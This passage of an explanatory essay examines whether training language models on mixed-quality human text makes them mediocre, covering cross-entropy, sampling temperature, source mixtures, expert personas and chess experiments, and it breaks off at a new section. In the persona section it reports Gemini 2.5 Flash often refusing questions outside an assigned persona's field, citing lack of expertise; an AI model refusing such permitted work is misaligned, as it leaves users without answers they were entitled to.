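# Does training on mixed human output bias language models toward the majority or the lower-quality share of the data?

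## The claim and the training it is about

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers make one by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the program predicts existing text well. Most of that text comes from the web, where writers differ widely in skill, honesty and opinion. A chemist explaining a reaction and a schoolboy guessing at his homework both contribute pages. The training mix is the whole collection of text, including how much of it comes from each kind of writer. A source is a writer or kind of writer. Many people infer from the mix that a model such as ChatGPT must write, reason or behave about as well as its typical source, or perhaps worse.

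The inference is a series of claims of uneven strength, some about mathematics and some about how companies build their models. It is probably so popular because it sounds almost like arithmetic.

### The claim as people make it

One exchange on an internet forum covers much of the dispute. A commenter guessed that OpenAI's GPT language models have roughly the average intelligence that a reader would infer from the internet. The commenter thought that bad material probably drags the models down, and that developers cannot leave it out because they need the quantity. Someone else answered that a model can simulate many writers, and that the prompt (the text a user supplies) determines which one. An average prompt would then produce an average writer, but a large enough model should also be able to simulate someone who writes advanced physics papers. The first commenter replied that the training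 data contains too few great novels for a model to learn to write one, but conceded that the mediocrity might come from later training instead.

Atomic Object's *Large Language Models Are Designed to Be Average*, a post on a software consultancy's blog, makes the case at more length. Training minimises prediction error over the whole mix, so on this account it favours whatever suits the typical example. There are dozens of quick and dirty algorithms online for every elegant one, and the volume of ordinary work dilutes the good. Quinn (2025), in *Is 'average' good enough?*, likewise describes models as averaging what people know, but he thinks that in mathematics and programming a model may well beat the average, though not a real expert. The theory doesn't easily explain this exception, because simple averaging would apply to mathematics too.

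The claim has an academic form too. David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, says in a press release from the University of South Australia (2025) that the creativity of these models is "capped at the level of an average human". Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the derivation. Cropley scores creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty. A word is effective, on his account, to the extent that it is a probable continuation ("mat" after "the cat sat on the"), and novel to the extent that it is improbable. If effectiveness is $e$, novelty is $1-e$, and creativity is

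$$C = e(1-e),$$

which peaks at $e = 1/2$, where $C = 0.25$. Cropley places that value at the boundary between everyday amateur work and professional work on a scale of human creativity.

The algebra is correct, but equating "effective" with "probable" assumes that the best continuation is always the most common one, which is false for hard problems that most people get wrong. The formula also scores one word at a time. A passage of a hundred words, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$, so a text that nobody has ever written can consist entirely of unsurprising words. Dolan adds that the analysis assumes greedy decoding (always taking the most likely word) or simple sampling, and that it simplifies the relation between novelty and effectiveness. Cropley also cites tests by other researchers in which AI stories and solutions ranked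 between the 40th and 50th percentile of human work. Those tests are evidence about the models tested, and that evidence doesn't depend on the formula.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the claim runs like this:

1. Training makes a model reproduce the distribution of its data, meaning how often each kind of text occurs there.
2. The model's typical answer is therefore the one that most of the data gives.
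3. Most human text is mediocre or worse.
4. Later training does not change this.

So the model must be mediocre.

The easiest premise to support is that most training text is low quality. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a random document from a leading laboratory's pretraining data is "total garbage", such as stock tickers, symbols and slop from all corners of the internet. He said that something like a Wall Street Journal article is extremely rare. This is harsher than the argument requires, but it supports the argument less than one might expect, because a page of stock tickers doesn't answer a question about tax law, even badly. For a given question, the relevant text is the text that resembles an answer, and it can be much better than a random page. Karpathy also said that at scale the noise somehow washes away and leaves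 some of the signal.

People seldom state the premise about later training, but their argument needs it because the chatbots they complain about have all had a good deal of later training. TechTarget's *Why AI writing can't be great* comes close to stating it, claiming that models have inherent tendencies that no prompt can remove. In its example, a model told never to use em dashes will write the same sentence with commas or semicolons instead. Even if that is right, it concerns what a user can achieve by prompting, whereas a developer can also train the model further.

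Another version of the complaint blames later training itself. *Great Writers Aren't Obsolete. AI Makes Them More Valuable Than Ever*, in American Greatness, calls AI prose "mediocre by design", first because the model picks the ending that a large share of writers would pick, and then because the people whom companies hire to rate answers reward it for playing safe. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern accepts only the part about later training. In a comment reproduced in the discussion thread *Why AI isn't going to make art*, he replies to the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang that models without such training are often wacky, bizarre or hilarious, and that ChatGPT is bland because tuning reduces a model that can mimic every style to a few. If Gwern is right, the fourth premise is false as it stands, because later training does change the output and makes it duller. The output could still be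 mediocre, but the training mix would no longer be the explanation, and a developer could fix the problem by tuning differently.

### Training and sampling

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers partly shape its training mix through curation, which means choosing, weighting, labelling or rewriting text before the model learns from it.

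For any prompt, a model has an output distribution, the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. The program writes by sampling, which means drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens these probabilities. At 1 the program uses them unchanged, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable token. Xie and Xie (2025) point out in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* that developers commonly set the temperature below 1 to get steadier accuracy, and that many systems also rule out unlikely tokens. Both choices change a finished model's answers without changing what it has learned.

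Post-training is all training after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning continues the imitation on a smaller set of selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score, and the procedure raises the probability of the tokens in the attempts that scored well. Karpathy gave Patel the example of a mathematics problem. The model tries it hundreds of times, someone looks up the answer in the back of the book, and every token in the successful attempts becomes more likely, including those in wrong turns. A score based on a known answer is a checkable reward. The other common kind is a preference reward, a score that developers derive from people's choices between pairs of answers.

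### Average, majority, mode and sample

If 55% of writers answer a question with A, 30% with B and 15% with C, then A is the most probable answer, or mode, for a base model that has learned these shares exactly. A is also the majority answer here, but with shares of 40%, 35% and 25% it would still be the mode even though most writers gave a different answer.

At temperature 1 the program reproduces the shares. Ask a hundred times and it answers A about 55 times, B about 30 times and C about 15 times. At a temperature $\tau$ it raises each probability $p_i$ to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

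$$p_\tau(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

For answers one token long, this gives:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 5% | under 1% |
| near 0 | practically 100% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

Answer A goes from a 25-point lead to being the only answer given, though only the setting has changed. The step from the first premise to the second leaves out this change. A model that faithfully reproduces its data gives the most common answer only as often as it appears in the data. For the model to give A every time, someone must lower the temperature or further training must concentrate the probabilities.

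The table has no "average answer", because A, B and C can't be averaged. Gwern makes the same point about letters, noting that nothing lies halfway between "a" and "b", so the sampling process has to pick one and can't change it afterwards. If A, B and C stood for the numbers 10, 20 and 60, the average would be 20.5, an answer none of the writers gave.

The talk of averages is correct in one sense. If an examiner graded the answers, the model's mean grade over many draws at temperature 1 would equal the mean grade of the writers who answer that question. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found this in a controlled experiment with simulated writers who each had some facts wrong. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the writers' own. They also stress that a model learns to mimic a group of people rather than any one person, so its individual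 answers vary as widely as the group's. At low temperature the model returns the most common answer, so its accuracy can be far above the group's if that answer is correct, or far below if it is wrong.

When a language model predicts numbers, its answers can drift toward the average. Xie and Xie gave ChatGPT details of 6,041 people from an American survey and asked it to predict what each had earned in 2004. Given only age, race and gender, it predicted nearly the same middling income for people who shared those traits, and its predictions varied much less than the real incomes. Adding occupation and past earnings restored some of the variation. Xie and Xie call this regression toward the mean and consider it inevitable, partly because a model has to represent an endlessly varied world with a finite number of parameters (its internal numbers).

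That part of their reasoning is weak. A bell curve has two parameters and can match any variance, so a limited model can get the spread right even though it loses the detail of who earns what. Their formula for variance supports this objection. It splits the total into variation between groups and variation within them. If a model sampled from the true distribution, finer groups would move variation from within groups to between them and leave the total unchanged. The total grew in the experiment because the predictions had too little variation within each group. That looks like the result of answering each question with a best guess, which is also what most people want when they ask for a prediction.

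*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human essays from 2021 with versions that language models had revised. Essays can't be averaged directly, so the paper represented each one as a point in a space where nearby points have similar meanings. The revised versions moved together in one direction, into a region with no human essays. If revision had pulled the essays toward their average, the revised versions would have gathered in the middle of the human ones. The plot reduces the space to two dimensions, so its geometry is only roughly reliable. Still, the result suggests that the sameness readers notice in AI prose is real and that "average" is the wrong word for it. Models also don't always choose the most common phrase. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that leading models overuse rare word sequences relative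 to paraphrases, although this and the other oddities it measured were smaller overall in a set of essays.

### Three worries under one name

"Mediocre" can mean that a model's answers are less skilled than they might be, that its opinions are the more common ones, or that its conduct is worse than anyone would want. People confuse these meanings, and the example with A, B and C shows why they should be kept separate. If the question is a sum and only B is correct, a model that reproduces the shares is wrong 70% of the time, and one that always gives the most common answer is wrong every time. If the question is whether a city should ban cars from its centre, no answer is correct. A model that reproduced the shares might then suit a pollster, while one that always gave A would leave out the views of the 45% who think otherwise. (Critics add that web text over-represents dominant views, so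 even a model that matched the shares in the text would give the wrong ones.) If C is the reply of someone who covers up a costly mistake at work, a model that reproduces the shares gives it 15% of the time, which is much too often even though C is far from the most common answer.

The worry about conduct gets the least attention in popular versions of the claim, but it follows from the same training. A 2026 post on the alignment blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares a pretrained model to an author who must work out the psychology of his characters. In its example story, Linda asks her friend David for a job reference, and David, who secretly wants the same job, writes a lukewarm one. Predicting that text well requires a model of David's motives as well as Linda's. Similarly, predicting the next post in a forum discussion requires some grasp of the participants' goals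 and dispositions, good and bad.

Evidence about one of the three does not settle the others. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compared models with 50 people on a set of memory tasks. The models scored near the maximum on all of them and failed to imitate human results closely, even when prompted to behave like people with limited memory. This is a counterexample to the idea that a model can do only what its average source can do, but it does not show whose politics a model's answers resemble or how often the model would write David's letter.

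Conversely, findings about opinion don't measure skill. In a user study, Abdulhai and colleagues found that extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the assigned question, but a neutral essay can be argued well or badly. The increase also doesn't show a pull toward the majority, unless most people have no view on the question.

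## What next-token training reproduces

The argument's first premise is that training makes a model reproduce the distribution of its data. This is close to a theorem if "distribution" means the distribution of what comes next after a particular stretch of text, which is what training scores the model on. Most people instead picture the distribution of the whole training mix.

### What the loss rewards

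The score is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln q$ across predictions, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The value of $-\ln q$ is 0 when $q$ is 1, about 0.69 when $q$ is one half, and about 4.6 when $q$ is one hundredth. Training adjusts the model to lower the average.

Suppose that a context $c$ (the text so far) occurs many times in the data, and that token $x$ follows it in a share $p(x \mid c)$ of cases. The average charge in that context is

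$$L = -\sum_x p(x \mid c)\,\ln q(x \mid c) = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q).$$

The first term, the entropy, depends only on how unpredictable the data is, so no model can reduce it. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true shares. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$ for every token. The ideal model therefore gives each continuation exactly its true share in that context.

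In the earlier example, with shares of 55% for A, 30% for B and 15% for C, a model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.97. A model that leans toward the typical answer, with 90% on A and 5% on each of the others, has a loss of 1.41. A model that puts 100% on A has an infinite loss if even one writer says B. The loss therefore penalises a model for being too sure of the typical answer, which is the opposite of the claim in Atomic Object's post that minimising prediction error favours whatever suits the typical example.

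The idea that models average their data may come from a different kind of training. If a program has to predict one number and is penalized by the square of its error, its best guess is the mean. Many older statistical methods work this way, but cross-entropy doesn't push predictions toward the mean.

This describes the ideal minimum of the training loss, which real training only approaches. Most contexts longer than a few words occur at most once in the data, so there are no meaningful shares of continuations to count, and the model has to generalise from similar contexts. How well it does so has to be tested by experiment.

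### How the context changes the mixture

Whatever follows a given context has a writer. If $s$ stands for a source, the ideal distribution is

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_s p(s \mid c)\,p(x \mid s, c), \qquad p(s \mid c) \propto p(s)\,p(c \mid s).$$

This is a mixture of the sources, weighted by both their shares of the training mix, $p(s)$, and how likely each source is to have written in this context. The popular version of the claim omits the second factor.

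Suppose experts write 10% of the text on some subject, so the odds that an expert wrote a given passage are 1 to 9. Suppose also that each cue in the prompt, such as a technical term used correctly, is twice as likely to come from an expert as from anyone else. Each cue then doubles the odds, so after $n$ cues they are $\frac{1}{9} \times 2^n$. For the last column of the table, assume also that experts get a certain question right 90% of the time and other people 30%.

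| Cues | Expert share of the mixture | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 36% |
| 3 | 47% | 58% |
| 5 | 78% | 77% |
| 10 | 99% | 89% |

The top row shows the part of the claim that is true. Given a question with no sign of who is answering, an ideal imitator answers like the people who usually answer such questions, and here most of them are not experts. But even if experts wrote 1% of the text instead of 10%, it would take only about three and a half more cues to make up the difference.

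Real cues overlap. A writer who uses one technical term correctly will probably use the next one correctly too, so ten correct terms are weaker evidence than ten independent cues. Some cues lower the odds, as a string of spelling mistakes might. It also matters who writes the continuation, which may not be the person who wrote the prompt. On a good forum, experts often answer beginners' questions, and a model that has learned this should give a naive question a good answer.

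At temperature 1, an ideal imitator's chance of answering a question correctly is a weighted average of its sources' chances, so on that question it can do no better than its best source and no worse than its worst. But the best source may be a chemist for one question and a tax lawyer for the next, so a model could still answer more questions correctly overall than any single writer.

Some researchers call a base model a simulator for this reason. In their view, it has no skill level of its own and continues a text as whichever writer the context suggests. The formula establishes this only for a perfect predictor, not for any existing model.

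### Evidence that models infer the writer

Chess allows a clean test because players have numerical ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models from scratch on 16 million online games. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned only to predict the next character. They received neither the rules nor the players' ratings.

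Karvonen then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes a text), to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. On the larger model, the probe was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on an untrained model with random weights was right 69.3% of the time, so training the model accounts for only about 21 percentage points of the accuracy.

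A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Karvonen also tested whether the skill information affects play. He subtracted the model's average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from its average activations in 2,000 games by strong players. He then added the resulting "skill vector" to the model's activations while it played against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. On a normal board, this raised the larger model's win rate (counting a draw as half a win) only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the vector cut it to 11.9%.

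The vector mattered more when each game opened with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen's explanation is that after a senseless opening the model predicts the moves of bad players. This fits his probe's results, which classed 99.4% of such games as low-skill, but the probe had only two classes and may have been reacting to positions unlike anything in its training. The jump in the win rate is stronger evidence, because the vector is a single fixed direction that carries no analysis of the position on the board, so the model must already have been able to play much better than it was playing.

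The quality of the games also did not limit how well the models played on a normal board. The average rating in the data was about 1,690, which Karvonen considers above the model's own strength. His two models were trained on identical data, but before any intervention the larger one won 64% of its games against Stockfish and the smaller one 46%, so the smaller model played worse than its data allowed.

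In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) asked how a model could separate truth from falsehood when nobody has labelled its training text as either. On what they call the classic view, the model would give the most frequent statement. They propose instead that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style, and that a model learns to treat these writers as a group, or "persona".

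Joshi and colleagues first tested Alpaca, a model with some post-training, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which false answers are common online. A probe on Alpaca's activations for the question alone predicted whether its answer would be true, with a score of about 65% out of a possible 100%, modestly better than guessing. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to most of the questions and tested it on the rest. Truthful answers, as scored by an automated judge, rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers cut them to 10%. The facts in the two sets of questions were unrelated, so they conclude that the extra training switched Alpaca to a persona it had already learned.

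Part of the improvement could simply come from the right answer in TruthfulQA often being "no", as they acknowledge. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share of true answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on falsehoods still lowered it to 31%. The evidence that a little training can make a model generally less truthful is stronger than the evidence that it can make one generally more truthful.

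Their other experiment used invented arithmetic so that they could control what each writer wrote. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 for a truthful writer, who added, and 1 for an untruthful one, who subtracted. They trained a small model on equations labeled with the writer's name. In one version, some writers were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly every one. When the model was given a new writer's true equations for three operators, it predicted true answers from that writer for a fourth. In the other version, each established writer was right about some operators and wrong about others, and there was little overlap between writers in what they got right. The model then predicted false answers even from the most truthful new writer, because the established writer who most resembled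 the new one was wrong about the fourth operator.

The data in the second version contained the true answer for every operator, but the people who gave the true answers did not resemble one another. Inferring the writer therefore helps only where good sources share something that bad ones lack, and it works poorly when an unreliable source writes like an expert. The experiment was also easier than real life because the model could read the writer's name.

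### Telling a model that it is an expert

Beginning a prompt with "You are a world-class expert in physics" gives the model a cue about the writer, but it does little to improve accuracy on questions with known answers. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published advice recommending prompts of this kind.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, found no gain from personas on 2,410 factual questions across four families of models. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, ran a similar test on six newer models, with 25 attempts at each question. On 198 PhD-level science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model's performance. On a second set, about engineering, law and chemistry, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved. When the persona's field did not match the question, the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to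 answer, typically citing a lack of expertise.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results for expert personas. Across nine models and 27 tasks, they helped or made no significant difference in at least 78% of the tasks, whichever model and style of persona was used. But adding details such as a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by as much as 30 points. Someone's favourite colour is not evidence of their ability, so that drop did not come from a sensible inference about the writer.

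Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short persona and to 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice. When told that it was a mathematics expert, it added 3 and 6 and answered that there were nine outcomes. However, the personas improved writing, formatting and the extraction of information from a text.

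*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in eight models on tasks from real conversations. Another language model, used as a judge, rated answers written under a persona higher for expert depth in seven of the eight models. The gain was nearly 20 points for the four Qwen models and about 8 for GPT-5.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing. Compliance with explicit instructions, such as a word limit, fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. The judge also rated correctness slightly higher in most of them, but it worked from a checklist, whereas Basil and Hu used questions with answer keys. An expert persona evidently makes text look more like an expert's, whether or not the content is better.

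Models may still infer the writer, because these results have other explanations. One is that claiming to be an expert is a poor cue, easier to fake than correct notation. In the formula, a cue counts only to the extent that experts produce it more often than other people do, and it is not obvious that people who call themselves world-class experts usually are.

Another possible explanation is that post-training has already moved chat models close to the best they can do. When Basil and colleagues also tried personas with little knowledge, o4-mini did worse as a layperson, a young child and a toddler, and GPT-4o did worse as a toddler. In Karvonen's games on a normal board, performance could likewise fall much further than it could rise. Lennart Meincke, one of Basil's co-authors, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people expected personas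 to help a great deal when language models first came out, but that "it matters less today". However, Zheng and colleagues found no gain in 2023, so it is unclear how much personas ever mattered for factual questions.

A third possibility is that the model never learned the answers to very hard questions, so no cue can bring them out. The tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also used mostly post-trained models, while the mixture formula describes a base model. They do show that users should not expect more right answers from naming an expert in the prompt.

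### The pull of probable text

Imitation also affects accuracy on tasks where the identity of the writer should make no difference. A shift cipher, for example, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding one is mechanical, so a likely sentence should be no easier to recover than a jumble of words. But McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

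GPT-4 also made errors on rare tasks. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are more than 100 times as common in internet text as those that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about poor planning when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer with 7/5 and 31.

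*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the effect to a Bayesian analysis of next-token prediction. In outline,

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher text}) \propto p(\text{cipher text} \mid \text{answer}) \times p(\text{answer}).$$

If a model applied the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and it would not matter how common the answer was in English. A model that applies the cipher imperfectly gives wrong answers some weight. If the cipher text makes the right answer 100 times more likely than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times more common in ordinary writing, the wrong answer comes out 10 times more likely overall.

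*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports an error that shows this on a small scale. GPT-4o had to decode two nonsense words, "udnler coptzh", with a shift of 3. It correctly decoded the second as "zlmqwe", but decoded the first as "ranker" instead of "rakibo".

Training a model to reason reduces the problem. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It usually did better than its predecessors and handled most of the rare tasks about as well as the common ones, forming acronyms from the second letter of each word almost perfectly, for example. When the tasks were harder, it again did worse on the rare versions, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on ciphers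 still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable, and on all four tasks where the probability of the answer varied, it tended to use more steps for the improbable ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest having the model run a program for such tasks, since a program's accuracy does not depend on how common its output is.

o1-preview is now two years old, and these percentages should not be read as a description of current models. Still, this is probably the best evidence for the first premise in its popular form, because how common a text is affected answers that it should not have affected. The pull is toward familiar text, however, which is different from bad text. GPT-4 turned jumbled words into good English. The pull does most harm where the right answer is something that hardly anyone has written, which includes new discoveries and corrections of popular errors.

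### Predicting people who know less

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that predicting people, as a language model must, can take more skill than the people themselves have. In his view, the task is therefore more demanding than the discussion so far suggests, in which an imitator at temperature 1 could at best match its best source.

A textbook exercise shows how. The author chooses the solutions 3 and 7, multiplies out to get $x^2 - 10x + 21 = 0$, and prints the equation first and the solutions after it. The author only had to multiply, but anyone who predicts the solutions from the equation has to solve it. This is consistent with the earlier mathematics, because the finished text is no better than what the author wrote. The predictor needs skill to make up for not knowing something the author knew when writing the first half.

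*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, gives an example from astronomy. Tycho Brahe spent years recording the position of Mars but never found the law that governs its path. Johannes Kepler found it later, using Brahe's records. A model trained on texts up to 1601 to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would have to do so without seeing the sky. The better it worked out how planets move, the lower its loss would be, so training would strengthen whatever parts of it captured laws that Brahe never knew.

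The argument correctly shows that imitating people does not logically limit a model to their abilities. But it concerns what the loss would reward, which training may not find. One astronomer's journal is a tiny part of any training mix, and rough rules of thumb would achieve much of the possible improvement in prediction. The page claims only that nothing in theory prevents a model from surpassing people, and says that current language models look "not quite there yet". According to one of its notes, models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. That case is close to the Brahe example, and it suggests that a model can learn to predict orbits without learning the law behind them.

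A later note on the same page reports that AI systems have begun to do new mathematical work, and they have since done more. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. This shows that a system built on human text can go beyond what people had managed, but it is weaker evidence about imitation, because reasoning models get a good deal of further training. The page's own example of a student surpassing its masters, the Go program AlphaGo, has the same weakness. AlphaGo learned from human games, but it also learned by playing against itself, and it searched ahead before each move.

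A model that had worked out the orbits might still not explain them correctly. It would predict the positions of Mars in the journal accurately, but where Brahe explained the motion, it would achieve the lowest loss by reproducing his theory that the Sun goes round the Earth. In the arithmetic experiment, Joshi and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. Their probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever kind of writer it was imitating, as if it had computed both and then output the one that fitted the name. To get the better theory from the model, someone would have to change the prompt or train it further.

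## When the commonest answer is right and when it is wrong

The argument's second premise is that a model typically gives the most common answer in its data. Even if that is true, the answer may still be good. People who get a question wrong often do so in different ways, so the right answer can be the most common one even when most people miss it. But if most people make the same mistake, a model that gives the most common answer will make it every time.

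### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose that 40% of writers answer a question correctly and the rest split evenly among six wrong answers, with 10% each. At temperature 1, a base model that has learned these shares is right 40% of the time. By the temperature formula given earlier, its chance of being right at a temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{0.4^{1/T}}{0.4^{1/T} + 6 \times 0.1^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 0.5$, the program gives the right answer with probability 0.16/0.22, or 73%. Near $T = 0$, it always gives the most common answer, which is right even though 60% of the writers were wrong.

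Now suppose that 45% of writers share one misconception, 40% are right, and 5% make each of three other errors. The most common answer is now the misconception.

| Temperature | Chance of being right, scattered errors | Chance of being right, shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 36% |
| 0.1 | practically 100% | 24% |
| near 0 | practically 100% | practically 0% |

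The slight rise to 43% in the last column comes from the rarer errors, which fade before the misconception takes over.

The writers are equally accurate in both cases, but a model sampled near temperature 0 gives the right answer only if that answer is more common than the most popular wrong one. If errors spread evenly over $n$ wrong answers, the right answer is the most common whenever more than $1/(n+1)$ of the writers give it. That is about 14% for six wrong answers and 1% for 99. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so more than half of the writers have to be right. A low temperature should therefore help more with the year of a treaty than with whether a popular belief about health is true.

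When an answer is longer than one token, a low temperature may not produce the most common answer, because the program applies the temperature to one token at a time. Suppose 35% of writers answer "Paris", 25% "New York", 20% "New Delhi" and 20% "New Orleans", and that "New" is a token. Near temperature 0 the program picks "New", which begins 65% of the answers, and then "York", even though "Paris" is the most common answer. One way around this is to sample many complete answers and keep the most common one. Abreu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of vote over a model's own outputs improved its performance.

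### Why plain sampling cannot beat the best expert

The earlier mixture formula implies that plain sampling can do no better than the best source on any single question. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain assumptions, plain sampling also can't beat the best source on a whole test, but low-temperature sampling can. In their setting, $k$ experts all answer the same questions, and each training example comes from one of them chosen at random. A perfect learner's distribution $\bar f$ is then a mixture that gives each expert a weight of $1/k$ on every question.

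Let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $r(x,y)$ the score for that answer. At temperature 1 the model's expected score is

$$\sum_y \bar f(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_y f_i(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

which is just the average of the experts' expected scores. Three experts who are right 70%, 50% and 30% of the time produce a model that is right 50% of the time. Because the weights are the same on every question, this also holds over a whole test, so the model can't beat the best expert.

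At lower temperatures this reasoning fails, because the model's distribution is no longer the average of the experts' distributions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, its mode does. (Their formula for temperature differs from the usual one, but both settle on the mode near 0.)

A model trained on a single expert's answers can be more accurate than that expert if it always gives its most likely answer. If the expert knows the best answer to every question but picks at random 30% of the time, choosing the most likely answer removes the resulting errors, which sampling would reproduce.

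The most common answer can also combine what different specialists know. Suppose ten specialists each know a different tenth of a subject and guess among 20 possible answers on the rest. On any given question, one specialist knows the answer and nine guess, so the right answer has a share of 14.5% and each wrong answer has 4.5%. The most common answer is therefore right on every question, although each specialist is right on only 14.5% of them.

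### Chess players who blunder in different ways

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters, called ChessFormers, on Lichess games by players rated below some maximum. Like Karvonen's models, the ChessFormers learned only from the text of the games. Each played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

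At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model's gain of about 500 points is very large, since a player rated that far above an opponent should score roughly 95% against them. At temperature 1, neither model outperformed the players it was trained on, as the proof predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them even at low temperature.

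The researchers looked for the source of the improvement in 100 low-temperature games by the model capped at 1000. In each position, they also sampled 100 moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The low temperature raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the explanation that a weak player often plays reasonably until a serious blunder at an important moment. Players blunder in different ways, so no single blunder is very probable, and a low temperature removes most of them.

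Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model capped at 1500 did not improve in the same way because its training data had too little variety. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found less variety in the data with higher caps. They also suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than random mistakes.

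That may be right, but it rests on three datasets, and a simpler explanation fits the same results. Models of this size, trained this way, may not be able to play much better than 1500. Two of them learned from quite different players and stopped at about the same level, as one would expect if the models were the limit. The measurements of variety can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues' description of the effect as a majority vote is also somewhat loose. After about move 15, nearly every position is unique in the data, so there is only one player's move to learn from in each. The model has to treat similar positions alike and in effect guess what other players would have played. A plot of the model's internal activations suggests that it does something like this, since positions with similar winning chances tended to lie close together.

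The researchers also ran existing language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on a reading comprehension test, and lower temperatures improved the scores. Removing noise therefore helps with ordinary language too, but the test doesn't show that a model surpassed its sources, because nobody measured how well the people who wrote its training text would have done.

Zhang and colleagues present the effect as the removal of errors, and say it is not evidence of new abstract reasoning or of solutions beyond a human expert. The chess programs that far surpass every human player did not reach that level by imitation alone. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a newsletter post about the paper, likewise treats the model as a way of extracting what a crowd knows. It compares the effect to Francis Galton's example of people guessing the weight of an ox at a fair, where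 the average guess was better than most individual ones. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because chess moves can't be averaged the way weight guesses can. A reader of the post objected that what everybody believes has often turned out to be wrong.

### Sources that know different things

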